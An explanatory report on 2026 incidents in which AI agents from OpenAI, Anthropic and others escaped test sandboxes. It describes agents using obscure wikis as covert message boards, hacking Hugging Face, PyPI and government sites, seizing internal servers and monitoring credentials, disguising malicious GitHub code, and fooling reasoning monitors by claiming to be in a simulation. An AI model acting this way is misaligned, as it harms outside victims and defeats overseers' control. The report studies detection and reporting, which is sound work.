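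The delay could also have destroyed the evidence. Kitts and colleagues could reconstruct the attack because copies of the packages, with names, authors and code, were still public in September. A victim of password guessing has only a log, which may be gone after four months and would contain no equivalent of "oai".

### What could an earlier attribution have changed?

Nobody could have proved in May that the agents were OpenAI's without the company's help, because the evidence from the wiki wasn't public yet. But RubyGems or one of the security companies could still have sent OpenAI a few package names and upload times and asked whether it recognised them. OpenAI could have checked them against its records of the agents. Even if the "oai" had been a prank or an attempt to frame the company, a private question would have done little harm.

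A message on 13 May would have been too late to prevent the problem from starting. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later traced its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to an internal test on 7 May. The agents' activity was also spreading inside OpenAI. Kitts and colleagues date the first message-board post in OpenAI's own package store to 12 May, the same day RubyGems closed sign-ups.

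But most of the harm was still to come. Agents began posting lists of links on the German wiki on 24 May and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, according to Willison. Fortune says they used the wiki for roughly two months. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. A message in mid-May would have reached OpenAI eleven days before the links appeared and roughly two months before the break-in.

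Whether OpenAI would have used that time depends on what it already knew. Willison sees two explanations for its silence towards RubyGems. Either it couldn't find the attack in its own records, even after the other incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell the registry. If it couldn't find the attack, a list of package names and times would have shown its staff where to look. If it already knew, a private message would have added little, though a public attribution could have alerted other registries and websites.

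An early investigation could plausibly have prevented the June uploads and much of the wiki activity, for example if it had led OpenAI to cut the agents' access to outside services. It is harder to guess whether it would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The agents responsible escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, and OpenAI might not have found that weakness by investigating RubyGems. But OpenAI would at least have known, two months before the break-in, that its agents would attack an outside service to finish a harmless lookup.

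## Why did agent activity on small public websites go unrecognised?

On 2 June 2026, a moderator deleted the agents' posts as spam on the German wiki that later helped researchers connect the RubyGems flood with OpenAI. The agents kept posting, and the public heard nothing about them until 4 September. By the end of that month, researchers had found signs of similar agents on at least ten other websites and in the records of a public scanning service. Most of these sites had received only a few odd posts or requests, and nobody had compared them across sites.

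### A message board on a dormant wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language website for programmers that anyone could edit until September. People had made only about 20 edits in the decade before the agents arrived. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts it along with several other small wikis.

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18,000 posts by AI agents. Other counts are lower because they cover less. KIberblick's *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (2026) reports that the posts were spread over six wikis and that the released data contains 14,666 edits, 13,403 of them on DseWiki. The agents created about 4,584 pages, while DseWiki's human users had written 2,640 since 2001.

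The agents were working on timed research tasks for OpenAI, as part of either training or testing. Each had to look up a series of statistics, such as wages in one US state after another. It had about fifteen minutes for the first answer but a minute or less for each later one. Many agents worked through the same list at different speeds, so an agent that was ahead could leave answers for the others. One agent posted the figure for Nevada, and another answered immediately when it got the same question twenty minutes later.

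OpenAI had apparently intended the agents to read the web but not write to it. The agents got round this by finding old websites with quirks that let read-only visitors make edits. They also tried to tamper with the wiki itself, which one outside security researcher considered a hacking attempt, though OpenAI disagreed. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, OpenAI described the episode as a misalignment incident. The agents were therefore rogue, even if most of what they did was closer to cheating in an exam than to attacking anyone.

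| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on a public practice wiki |
| 24 May | Agents first manage to post on DseWiki |
| 2 June | The moderator notices spam and starts deleting it |
| 16 June | A surge begins, with about 13,000 edits in a week |
| 21 June | Addresses linked to OpenAI first visit the wiki |
| 22 June | The agents almost stop posting |
| 1–2 July | Agents make their last edits |
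| Late August | Researchers find the posts |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their report |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms that the agents were its own |

### What the moderator could see

The first posts were lists of links to other websites. Spammers have left lists like these on open wikis for decades, so deleting them was the obvious response.

From 16 June the posts were much stranger. Agents wrote to each other directly, compared deadlines and passed on answers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they used 3,700 different names over six weeks. About half of the agents chose names that suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" or "OAIResearchMar26", according to Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters report, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

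The wiki's public server logs included the IP address behind each edit. About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Another 197 came through AWS, the cloud company DigitalOcean, and Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

Someone who put the names and addresses together in June might well have suspected OpenAI, but Azure has many other customers, and anyone can type "OpenAI" into a name field. One agent registered an account that imitated a site administrator's, so a name on this wiki was poor evidence of who was posting.

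The moderator also had little time to investigate. Business Today (2026) reports that they spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one, tens of hours in total. During the surge, the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The agents replaced the front page with lists of links nine times, and the moderator restored it each time. On 19 June an agent noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made a backup whose name began with ZZZ. Other agents copied the idea.

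The moderator may have realised at some point that these were AI agents. On the morning of 4 September, Leitner posted a notice that blamed heavy activity by AI agents in recent months and ended open editing. But the researchers published on the same day, so the notice doesn't show when either Leitner or the moderator realised. Reuters couldn't reach the moderator.

### Did anyone send an abuse report?

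There is no public record of an abuse report. Satter and Seetharaman write in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that Leitner said he would "prefer not to answer" when Reuters asked whether he had been in touch with the authorities. Someone may have complained privately to Microsoft or OpenAI, since abuse reports are not normally made public.

Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI discovered the wiki on about 21 June and stopped the agents the next day. The inference looks sound, because the posts and similar agent activity on the scanning service collapsed on the same day, and a moderator deleting pages on one wiki couldn't have caused both. On 26 June, 33 addresses linked to the company visited the wiki. OpenAI hasn't explained how it learned of the posts. A complaint or its own monitoring could have alerted it.

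If the moderator had reported the link spam to Microsoft on 2 June, and the Azure account belonged to OpenAI, Microsoft's notice would have gone directly to OpenAI. It would have arrived two weeks before the surge and 19 days before the first visit from an address linked to the company.

But the notice would have described spam on a website that almost nobody used. The badly run Dutch host that Bijmans and colleagues studied passed on very few complaints of this kind. Microsoft presumably does better, though it would have had little reason to hurry. A complaint that quoted the agents' names and messages would have been far more useful to OpenAI than one that only reported spam.

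OpenAI discovered the activity itself but didn't warn anyone else. Leitner said on 9 September that the company still hadn't contacted him. OpenAI's 26 August report on the break-in at Hugging Face didn't mention the wiki. A spokesperson defended the omission, saying the two incidents were unrelated. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged investigation.

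### Searching for places where agents could write

Von Arx and colleagues found DseWiki by working out where agents were likely to go. After the Hugging Face break-in, they began looking for other rogue agents and considered where one with restricted access could leave a message. A suitable website would be easy to reach from a command line, have no sign-up or bot filter, and accept edits despite the agent's restrictions.

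They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, which kinds of software might qualify. TNW's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* reports that they chose Kimi to avoid triggering other models' safety filters. Its list included "Forums, bulletin boards, early wikis", as quoted in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). When they asked for specific names, the second wiki program it gave was the ancestor of DseWiki's software.

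A search like this can work even if no victim notices or reports anything, but someone needs a reason to run it. Here the reason was a serious break-in that had already happened. The agents' first post on DseWiki came 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July, so the same search in June could have given an early warning.

People would have learned from the warning that OpenAI's agents sometimes ignored restrictions to finish a task, but not that Hugging Face was in danger. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers think different agents attacked Hugging Face, because the agents on the wiki had permission to access the web, while the attackers had to escape from a closed environment.

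### Volunteers find more websites

Once the researchers released the posts, other people could search for matching ones elsewhere. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, whom Kitts and colleagues credit with spotting the RubyGems packages, had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases. He belongs to a volunteer group called Swarmchasers, which had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

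Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six people or groups. Some had looked for identical strings of text on different sites, others for similar usernames or for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. They could also trace some of the posts to Azure addresses.

Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, found agents' messages on at least 10 sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 sites that nobody had previously reported, and Von Arx's group counted 23. All the investigators agreed that there were more than 10, but Reuters couldn't verify each site. "We have no idea how much is out there," said Von Arx, who thought every estimate was incomplete.

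Many of the sites were obscure. They included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers and a hobbyist site about text editors. Agents also used link shorteners at Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. Most of the volunteers' finds were just a handful of posts. A teacher who found three strange messages on an old class wiki would probably delete them and forget about them, and many owners may never have looked.

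This evidence varies in strength. A long, peculiar string that appeared on two sites in June is hard to explain by chance. An interest in Iowa's cancer figures is much weaker evidence, since students and other companies' agents might look them up too. Axios noted that volunteers hadn't linked most of the new sites to any company, because they could read the messages but couldn't tell who was running the agents. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

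The Wikimedia Foundation, the much larger organisation that runs Wikipedia, published its findings on 5 October, a month after the first report on DseWiki. It reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026) points out in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that Wikimedia discovered this itself and that the agents didn't succeed in hacking anything.

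### Thousands of requests through a scanning service

Agents also left traces on urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web address on a user's behalf and reports what it finds. Many of these reports are public. An agent that can't open a page directly can ask the service to open it and then read the report.

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) collected about 30,000 scans from urlquery.net that agents may have requested between November 2025 and September 2026. Transluce, an organisation that studies how AI systems behave, published their report, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*.

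The earliest evidence is the weakest. In November 2025, a person or an agent used the service in bursts to look for Thai government data and historical statistics on theme parks. These attempts resemble what agents did later, but they were fairly simple, and a person with a script could have made them.

A sequence of requests from 6 March 2026 looks much more like the work of an agent. The sender first requested Thai drug-enforcement statistics directly. When that failed, it tried a service that turns web pages into text, and then a more elaborate workaround. From mid-April, the same workaround appeared in thousands of requests, many of which targeted the same data sources as the agents on DseWiki. Cable and colleagues found similar requests as late as 16 September, so some agents may have continued after OpenAI's apparent intervention in June.

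The March sequence came four months before the attack on Hugging Face, but it would have been very hard to recognise at the time. Mid-April is a more realistic date for a warning, because by then there were thousands of similar requests in one place.

The agents' methods became more ambitious from November to June, so Cable and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned the behaviour during training, though they don't regard this as proved. If they are right, the early requests were a sign that training was rewarding something OpenAI didn't want. Only OpenAI had the records to check this.

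### Attempts to break into data providers

Three times in May and June, agents tried to hack the organisations whose data they wanted:

| Target | Date in 2026 | Connection with the agents on DseWiki |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | None established |
| Data USA, a provider of public statistics | 28 May | Similar targets, methods and timing |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body | 20–21 June | Similar targets, methods and timing |

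All three began as ordinary attempts to retrieve data. When the agents couldn't get it by normal means, they tried common attacks on websites. They made only a few such attempts, and Cable and colleagues found no sign that any succeeded. However, the public scans are an incomplete record. Users can also request private scans, and the agents may have had other ways to reach the same sites.

urlquery.net's servers opened the pages, so the targets' logs would probably have linked the requests only to that service, just as requests sent to London councils through RubyDoc.info could be traced only to that site. A security team might reasonably ignore a few failed probes from a known scanning service.

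The staff of urlquery.net were better placed to see a pattern because all the scans went through their systems. But people submit dangerous web addresses to the service on purpose, so one containing an attack wouldn't have stood out. The clearest oddity was the subject matter, since security researchers don't usually send a malware scanner thousands of requests for public statistics. However, people building a system to find malicious pages have no reason to make it check for that.

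On 23 September, the day Cable and colleagues published their findings, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites. OpenAI issued a statement acknowledging its involvement. Cable and colleagues think the announcement probably covers the attempt on the health institute that they had found, which took place three months earlier.

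Albanese's account doesn't fully match the public scans. He spoke of infiltration, but the scans contain only failed attempts on one government body. The agents may have got into other websites or used a route that left no public record. OpenAI's acknowledgement confirms that its agents were involved, but not that they made every attempt in the scans.

### Which agents were OpenAI's?

OpenAI's confirmations cover only part of the activity. For the rest, the case rests on similarities that outsiders noticed:

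| Activity | Basis for linking it to OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on DseWiki | OpenAI's statement of 5 September | Confirmed |
| Intrusions at Australian government websites | OpenAI's reply to Albanese's announcement | Confirmed in general, though not for every attempt |
| Attempt on Data USA | Similar targets, methods and timing | Inferred, with good evidence |
| Posts on other small websites | Matching text, names and questions, and some Azure addresses | Inferred, with evidence that varies by site |
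| Activity on Wikimedia's systems | Wikimedia's own attribution | Inferred by the operator |
| Scans from March and April | Similar methods and data sources | Plausible |
| Attempt on the University of New Mexico | No direct link to the confirmed agents | Unknown |
| Scans from November 2025 | Similar subjects but simpler methods | Weak, and possibly not agents at all |

Any of the inferred cases could involve another company's agents. Several developers train models on web research, and agents with similar tasks and restrictions might find the same workarounds. If other companies' agents were involved, the problem would be more widespread, and any complaint to OpenAI about those cases would have gone to the wrong developer.

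### Small nuisances that nobody added up

A question about cancer in Iowa seems odd on one hobbyist's website, but if it appears on several unrelated sites within a few weeks, an automated system is probably generating it. The teacher in Massachusetts and the tech workers in Poland had no way of knowing about each other, and none had suffered enough harm to justify hours of investigation.

Even Wikimedia's case fits this description. Millions of requests could overwhelm a hobbyist's server, but Wikipedia's readers send far more than that every day. The harm was small relative to Wikimedia's size, and Wikimedia had the staff and logs to investigate.

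The investigators did not need special access. Six days after the first report, KIberblick's *OpenAIs Agenten* (2026) put the number of further websites at more than 20, and volunteers had done much of the searching with ordinary tools. Nobody had managed this during the three months when the posts were already public, because there was no confirmed example to give people names and phrases to search for.

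The searches also worked because these websites keep public records. DseWiki saves every edit longer than 64 characters, so Von Arx and colleagues could rebuild most of the pages that the moderator had deleted. The scanning service publishes its reports. Most companies keep their server logs private, so if the forty shop owners' agents guessed passwords at forty suppliers, volunteers would have nothing to search until somebody persuaded the suppliers to share their logs.

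## Who raised the alarm when agents broke into companies' systems?

A company with an intruder in its servers has much more reason to complain than the owner of an old wiki. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security staff noticed within about two and a half days. They told the police and the public, but didn't know whose agents they were. Other victims noticed nothing. Anthropic's Claude models had broken into at least four organisations since January, and Anthropic only discovered this when it searched its own records in July and August.

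All of these agents were taking tests of their hacking skills. They count as rogue because nobody had told them to attack a real company, only a practice target.

### Early signs inside OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do and ran the test in sandboxes, closed environments that should have had no internet access. The agents could still reach one shared service, an internal copy of a program named Artifactory that supplied them with software packages. They used it as a message board and to reach the internet. They were looking for the answers to the test and guessed that Hugging Face might host them.

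OpenAI's staff saw parts of this well before the break-in. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says an internal team noticed an agent using the message board around 26 May, along with some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged something in the research environment that was probing other machines for ways in. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both to leave messages and to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.

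The agents then overloaded Artifactory, taking it down late on 4 July. A second alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

OpenAI only partly explains why neither alert ended the tests. It reports the advice of 27 June but not the reasons for it. The most likely reason is that hacking was the purpose of the exercise, so an alert about hacking seemed harmless once responders had traced it to ExploitGym. On 5 July they seem to have treated the problem as a security hole, and they closed it. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't realise at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered that agents were communicating.

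But the 27 June responders had already seen the message board, so by 5 July OpenAI had most of the evidence, spread among people who hadn't put it together. Because OpenAI owned all the records, it had less excuse for missing the pattern than an abuse desk that receives six of forty complaints.

The rebuilt service went online early on 6 July, but less than two days later, by just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents had found another way to the internet. Between those dates, OpenAI sent one report to an outside company, telling Artifactory's developer, JFrog, about the flaw the agents had used. Such a report gets the software fixed, but it isn't designed to warn the companies an agent might attack next.

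Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly checked this account of the early signs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7–13 July. That period begins two days after the second alert. Their investigation found that about 1,200 agents took part in the unsanctioned exchanges that week (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

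OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but it is easier to design a monitor for an attack that has already happened, and the alerts of 27 June and 5 July also reached staff. OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts is probably more important. Under this rule, on-call teams should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

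### Earlier visits to Hugging Face

Agents had also used Hugging Face without permission seven weeks before the July break-in. On 26 May, agents in a different research project found six access keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. The agents used these keys to create a repository and set up small programs on Hugging Face that passed on web requests. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the break-in.

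The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) reports that independent investigators found that agents had taken over two user accounts and sent oddly structured files to Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's timeline for 26 May also mentions two accounts, so the two sources may partly cover the same activity.

Hugging Face would have had trouble spotting the May visits, because the agents used valid keys on a site where people upload data and programs all day. The keys' owners might have noticed a strange repository in their accounts. If they had, they would probably have deleted it and changed the key, much as the wiki moderator deleted the lists of links.

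### How Hugging Face noticed

The July attack was much harder to miss. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, a specially made file caused one of Hugging Face's servers to return confidential information. Over the weekend the agents ran their own code on 41 servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company credits an automated system in which a language model separates real signs of trouble from everyday noise in security records. Several signals together revealed the intrusion.

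The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the agents' last action at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off their access. Hugging Face therefore noticed and ended the attack within 58 hours of the first leak. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

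Few victims could have done as well. Hugging Face's staff used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which they say took hours instead of the usual days. The attackers also left a lot of evidence. By noze's count, they carried out 7,677 actions on 11 July alone. An agent that got in with one guessed password and copied one file would have left far less.

### Did Hugging Face complain to anyone's abuse desk?

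Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It didn't mention any report to a network, a host or another service, though it may have sent some privately. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says the company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Combs (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment. The agency has no role in OpenAI's account of how the two companies identified the attacker.

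Some indirect evidence suggests that the usual clean-up hadn't happened. From 9 to 13 July the agents kept stolen credentials and attack tools in somebody else's account at an online storage service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". Some of those files were still public when OpenAI began its response on 19 and 20 July, about a week after the attack had ended. Hugging Face's investigators had come across the same account. They may not have reported it, they may have found it only a few days earlier, or the service may have been slow to act.

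Quick removal might have made the attacker harder to identify. OpenAI's responders made the connection by finding Hugging Face's credentials among the files they had preserved from that account. If an abuse desk had deleted everything on 14 July without keeping a copy, OpenAI could have missed the connection. The RubyGems investigation also depended on copies that had survived the clean-up.

Complaints to the other companies whose services the agents used would mostly have reached bystanders. The agents sent some of their traffic through a vulnerable application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and some through free public web tools. Modal could have warned its customer, who could have shut the application down. That would have closed one of the agents' routes, but neither Modal nor the customer would necessarily have learned who was running the agents.

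Hugging Face did write to some AI companies, but about safety filters that had stopped its staff from analysing the attack with commercial models. The filters blocked the logs because the logs contained real attack commands, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face doesn't mention asking any of the companies whether the agents were theirs.

That question probably didn't seem worth asking. In the disclosure, Hugging Face suggested that the attack came from either a commercial model tricked into ignoring its rules or a downloaded model without restrictions. Both explanations involve a human attacker. Hugging Face didn't suggest that an AI developer had lost control of its own test.

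### How the two companies made the connection

OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public disclosure. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives the date as 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI.) Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, which operated the agents, were now in contact, but neither knew that the other had the information it was missing.

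The alarm that finally led OpenAI to discover its connection to the break-in at Hugging Face came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, when its monitoring tool reported unusual activity around Artifactory. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says these actions were unrelated to the break-in, so the discovery was partly luck. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that day, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

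Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. By then the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. A capable agent may therefore be able to interfere with a developer's internal monitoring. A victim's complaint doesn't have this weakness, because the agent would also have to tamper with another company's records.

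On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found the Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after discovering the break-in to its systems, and that it had found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

The server's name would have been very useful in an abuse report. It isn't clear when Hugging Face found it, and on 16 July the company still said it didn't know which model the attacker was using. Even if its staff had the name, they could reasonably have thought OpenAI was another victim, since attackers often send traffic through machines they have hacked. A report meant to warn a fellow victim would have worked just as well. OpenAI's staff had rebuilt the server on 6 July after finding an intruder in it, so a message with its name and a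 few timestamps would have given them a very strong lead.

Such a message on 14 July would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but it could have stopped the tests five days sooner, before the agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

### Anthropic's victims hadn't noticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside company, Irregular, had built the practice environments. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

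In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, Python's main package registry. In the last, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

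Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them by the time it published on 30 July, and neither had noticed the activity or contacted Anthropic. The earliest incident dated from April, about three months before Anthropic knew of it. Hugging Face had noticed an attack that involved thousands of actions over a weekend, but those two organisations missed intrusions that Anthropic says used basic techniques such as trying weak passwords.

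PyPI's security systems caught the malicious package and automatically removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it. One was a security company's scanner, which checks new packages for malware. Claude used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's systems. Anthropic later told PyPI's staff what had happened. As at RubyGems, the registry had removed the harmful package without finding out that an AI developer's test was behind it.

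The scan of 9,000 targets should have been the easiest part for outsiders to notice, but Anthropic doesn't mention any complaints about it. Some complaints may have reached the company that hosted the test machines and gone no further, as usually happened at the Dutch host that Bijmans and colleagues studied. If a complaint did reach a company running hacking tests, that company might have taken it for a false alarm.

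The first search missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. Anthropic explained in a longer assessment in September that it had found the incident in August while collecting records for METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million records, and software picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine more closely. Anthropic found no further incidents of similar severity and says it has told everyone affected.

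These searches can find attacks that no victim noticed, but they can miss others. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. A log kept by PyPI or the scanner's owner would show the upload or the stolen credentials without the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

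Anthropic had at first accepted the same excuse. In July it described the incidents as closer to a failure of setup than of the models' behaviour, partly because the models had said they thought the targets were simulated. After more tests, it concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the targets were real and had acted recklessly.

Axios reported that, within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems in pre-release tests. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems.

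### The volunteer who refused the code

In the UK case, outsiders probably noticed before the people running the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a hacking exercise and deliberately allowed them internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

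The most serious incident was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, the code-sharing site. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, the agent opened a GitHub account, tried to persuade one of the project's maintainers to accept its code, and invented other people to support the request. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

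The agent must still have been running when it made those edits. AISI's own alarm went off on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the activity began, and staff ended every run within an hour. The challenge on GitHub very likely came before the alarm, though it could have come during that last hour.

AISI doesn't mention a complaint from the maintainer. A complaint to GitHub could have got the fake accounts closed, but GitHub would have had trouble tracing them to AISI because the agent had used the anonymity network Tor. AISI's own security monitoring wasn't designed to watch AI agents, but it detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, which is unusual enough to raise an alarm.

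AISI then told GitHub, which helped it remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. The notification went from the operator to the platform and then to the victims, the reverse of a normal abuse report. AISI's 23 October paper, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack.

### OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations

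OpenAI has sent such notices on a much larger scale, notifying more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the notices resulted from a wide review of its models' behaviour that OpenAI began after the Hugging Face attack.

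Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that four Australian government bodies were among those notified. The agents had gone too far on the organisations' websites during training and testing. In some cases, OpenAI said, they had only used the internet in ways it hadn't intended, so not all of the organisations were broken into. OpenAI still considers the attack on Hugging Face the most severe incident it has found.

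In such a notice, a developer can identify the model involved, its task and the other organisations the same agents visited, which no victim could do in an abuse report. The recipient also learns that the visitor was an AI agent.

But the notices came late. The public traces of OpenAI's agents on other people's websites go back to at least May, and the agents tried to get into the Australian health institute in June. OpenAI is reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), and had said the review could take months. Website operators who delete their logs after 30 or 90 days might no longer be able to check what the agents did.

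Some of the notices may also have gone unread, as many apparently did in the German experiment with hacked websites. An unexpected email saying that an AI company's agents had misused a website could easily look like a scam. The total also doesn't show how many recipients had already noticed something but complained to the wrong company or not at all.

### Who noticed first?

The table includes the two earlier cases. "Report" here means any message about the activity from anyone to someone who could act on it. All dates are in 2026.

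| Case | First harm | First to notice | First known report | Who identified the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | 5 May | Mend.io, 11 May | Mend.io to RubyGems, 11 May | Outside researchers, 11 September |
| DseWiki | 24 May | The moderator, 2 June | None known before the researchers published on 4 September | Outside researchers, 4 September |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Hugging Face to law enforcement, by 16 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help, 20 July |
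| Anthropic's first three incidents | April at the earliest | PyPI's software for the package; otherwise Anthropic, 23–24 July | Anthropic to the victims, 27 July | Anthropic, by 24 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | Anthropic to the victims, August or September | Anthropic, August |
| AISI's test | 25 July at the earliest | Probably the maintainer, by 28 July | AISI to GitHub, after 28 July | AISI, 28 July |

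The DseWiki row leaves out OpenAI's own probable discovery of the posts in June, which it kept to itself.

In four of the six rows, someone outside the company or institute running the agents noticed a problem within nine days of the first harm. None of them is known to have told the operator. Hugging Face came closest, but it mentioned OpenAI's server only after OpenAI had called. Where victims did notice, the warning failed at the third of the five steps, getting the report to the right party. Most of Anthropic's cases failed at the first step.

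Hugging Face's public disclosure did more to raise the alarm in these cases than any private complaint. It gave OpenAI's responders something to compare their findings with, and OpenAI's announcement then led Anthropic to search its records. The attack also prompted the search that uncovered the German wiki, which led to the source of the RubyGems packages. Every identification in the table except AISI's can be traced to that 16 July post. If Hugging Face had repaired its servers and kept quiet, as companies often do, at least two of Anthropic's victims might still not know that an agent had been in their systems.

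## Can the recipient of a report tell that an AI agent is responsible?

Hugging Face had thousands of recorded events to study, but it couldn't tell whose AI had attacked it or that nobody had ordered the attack. An abuse desk may have only twenty lines from a stranger's log. Those lines can suggest that software was choosing the steps, but they seldom identify the model. They also can't show what the operator had told the agent to do, which the desk would need to know to distinguish a rogue agent from a misused one.

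### Clues in ordinary logs

Nearly every report includes a source address. An address at a cloud company makes it less likely that the source is a person at a home computer, but most programs on rented servers have nothing to do with AI. Agents also run from homes. In June 2026 the security company Sysdig watched someone develop an automated hacking tool that used a language model to make its decisions. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) lists the tool's four source addresses, all at residential internet providers in India. An attacker can also hide behind a stranger's home connection, as some botnet operators do.

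OpenAI's crawlers often identify themselves in the headers of their web requests, but anyone can make a program send a different name.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) looked for clues that are harder to fake. They set up nine decoy websites with various defences against bots, then sent six AI web agents and older kinds of bot to them. They recorded each visitor's network traffic, request headers and browser features, such as fonts and screen size. Network traffic helps identify a visitor's software because a program opens an encrypted connection by sending an unencrypted list of the encryption methods it supports, and the list's contents and order depend on the software.

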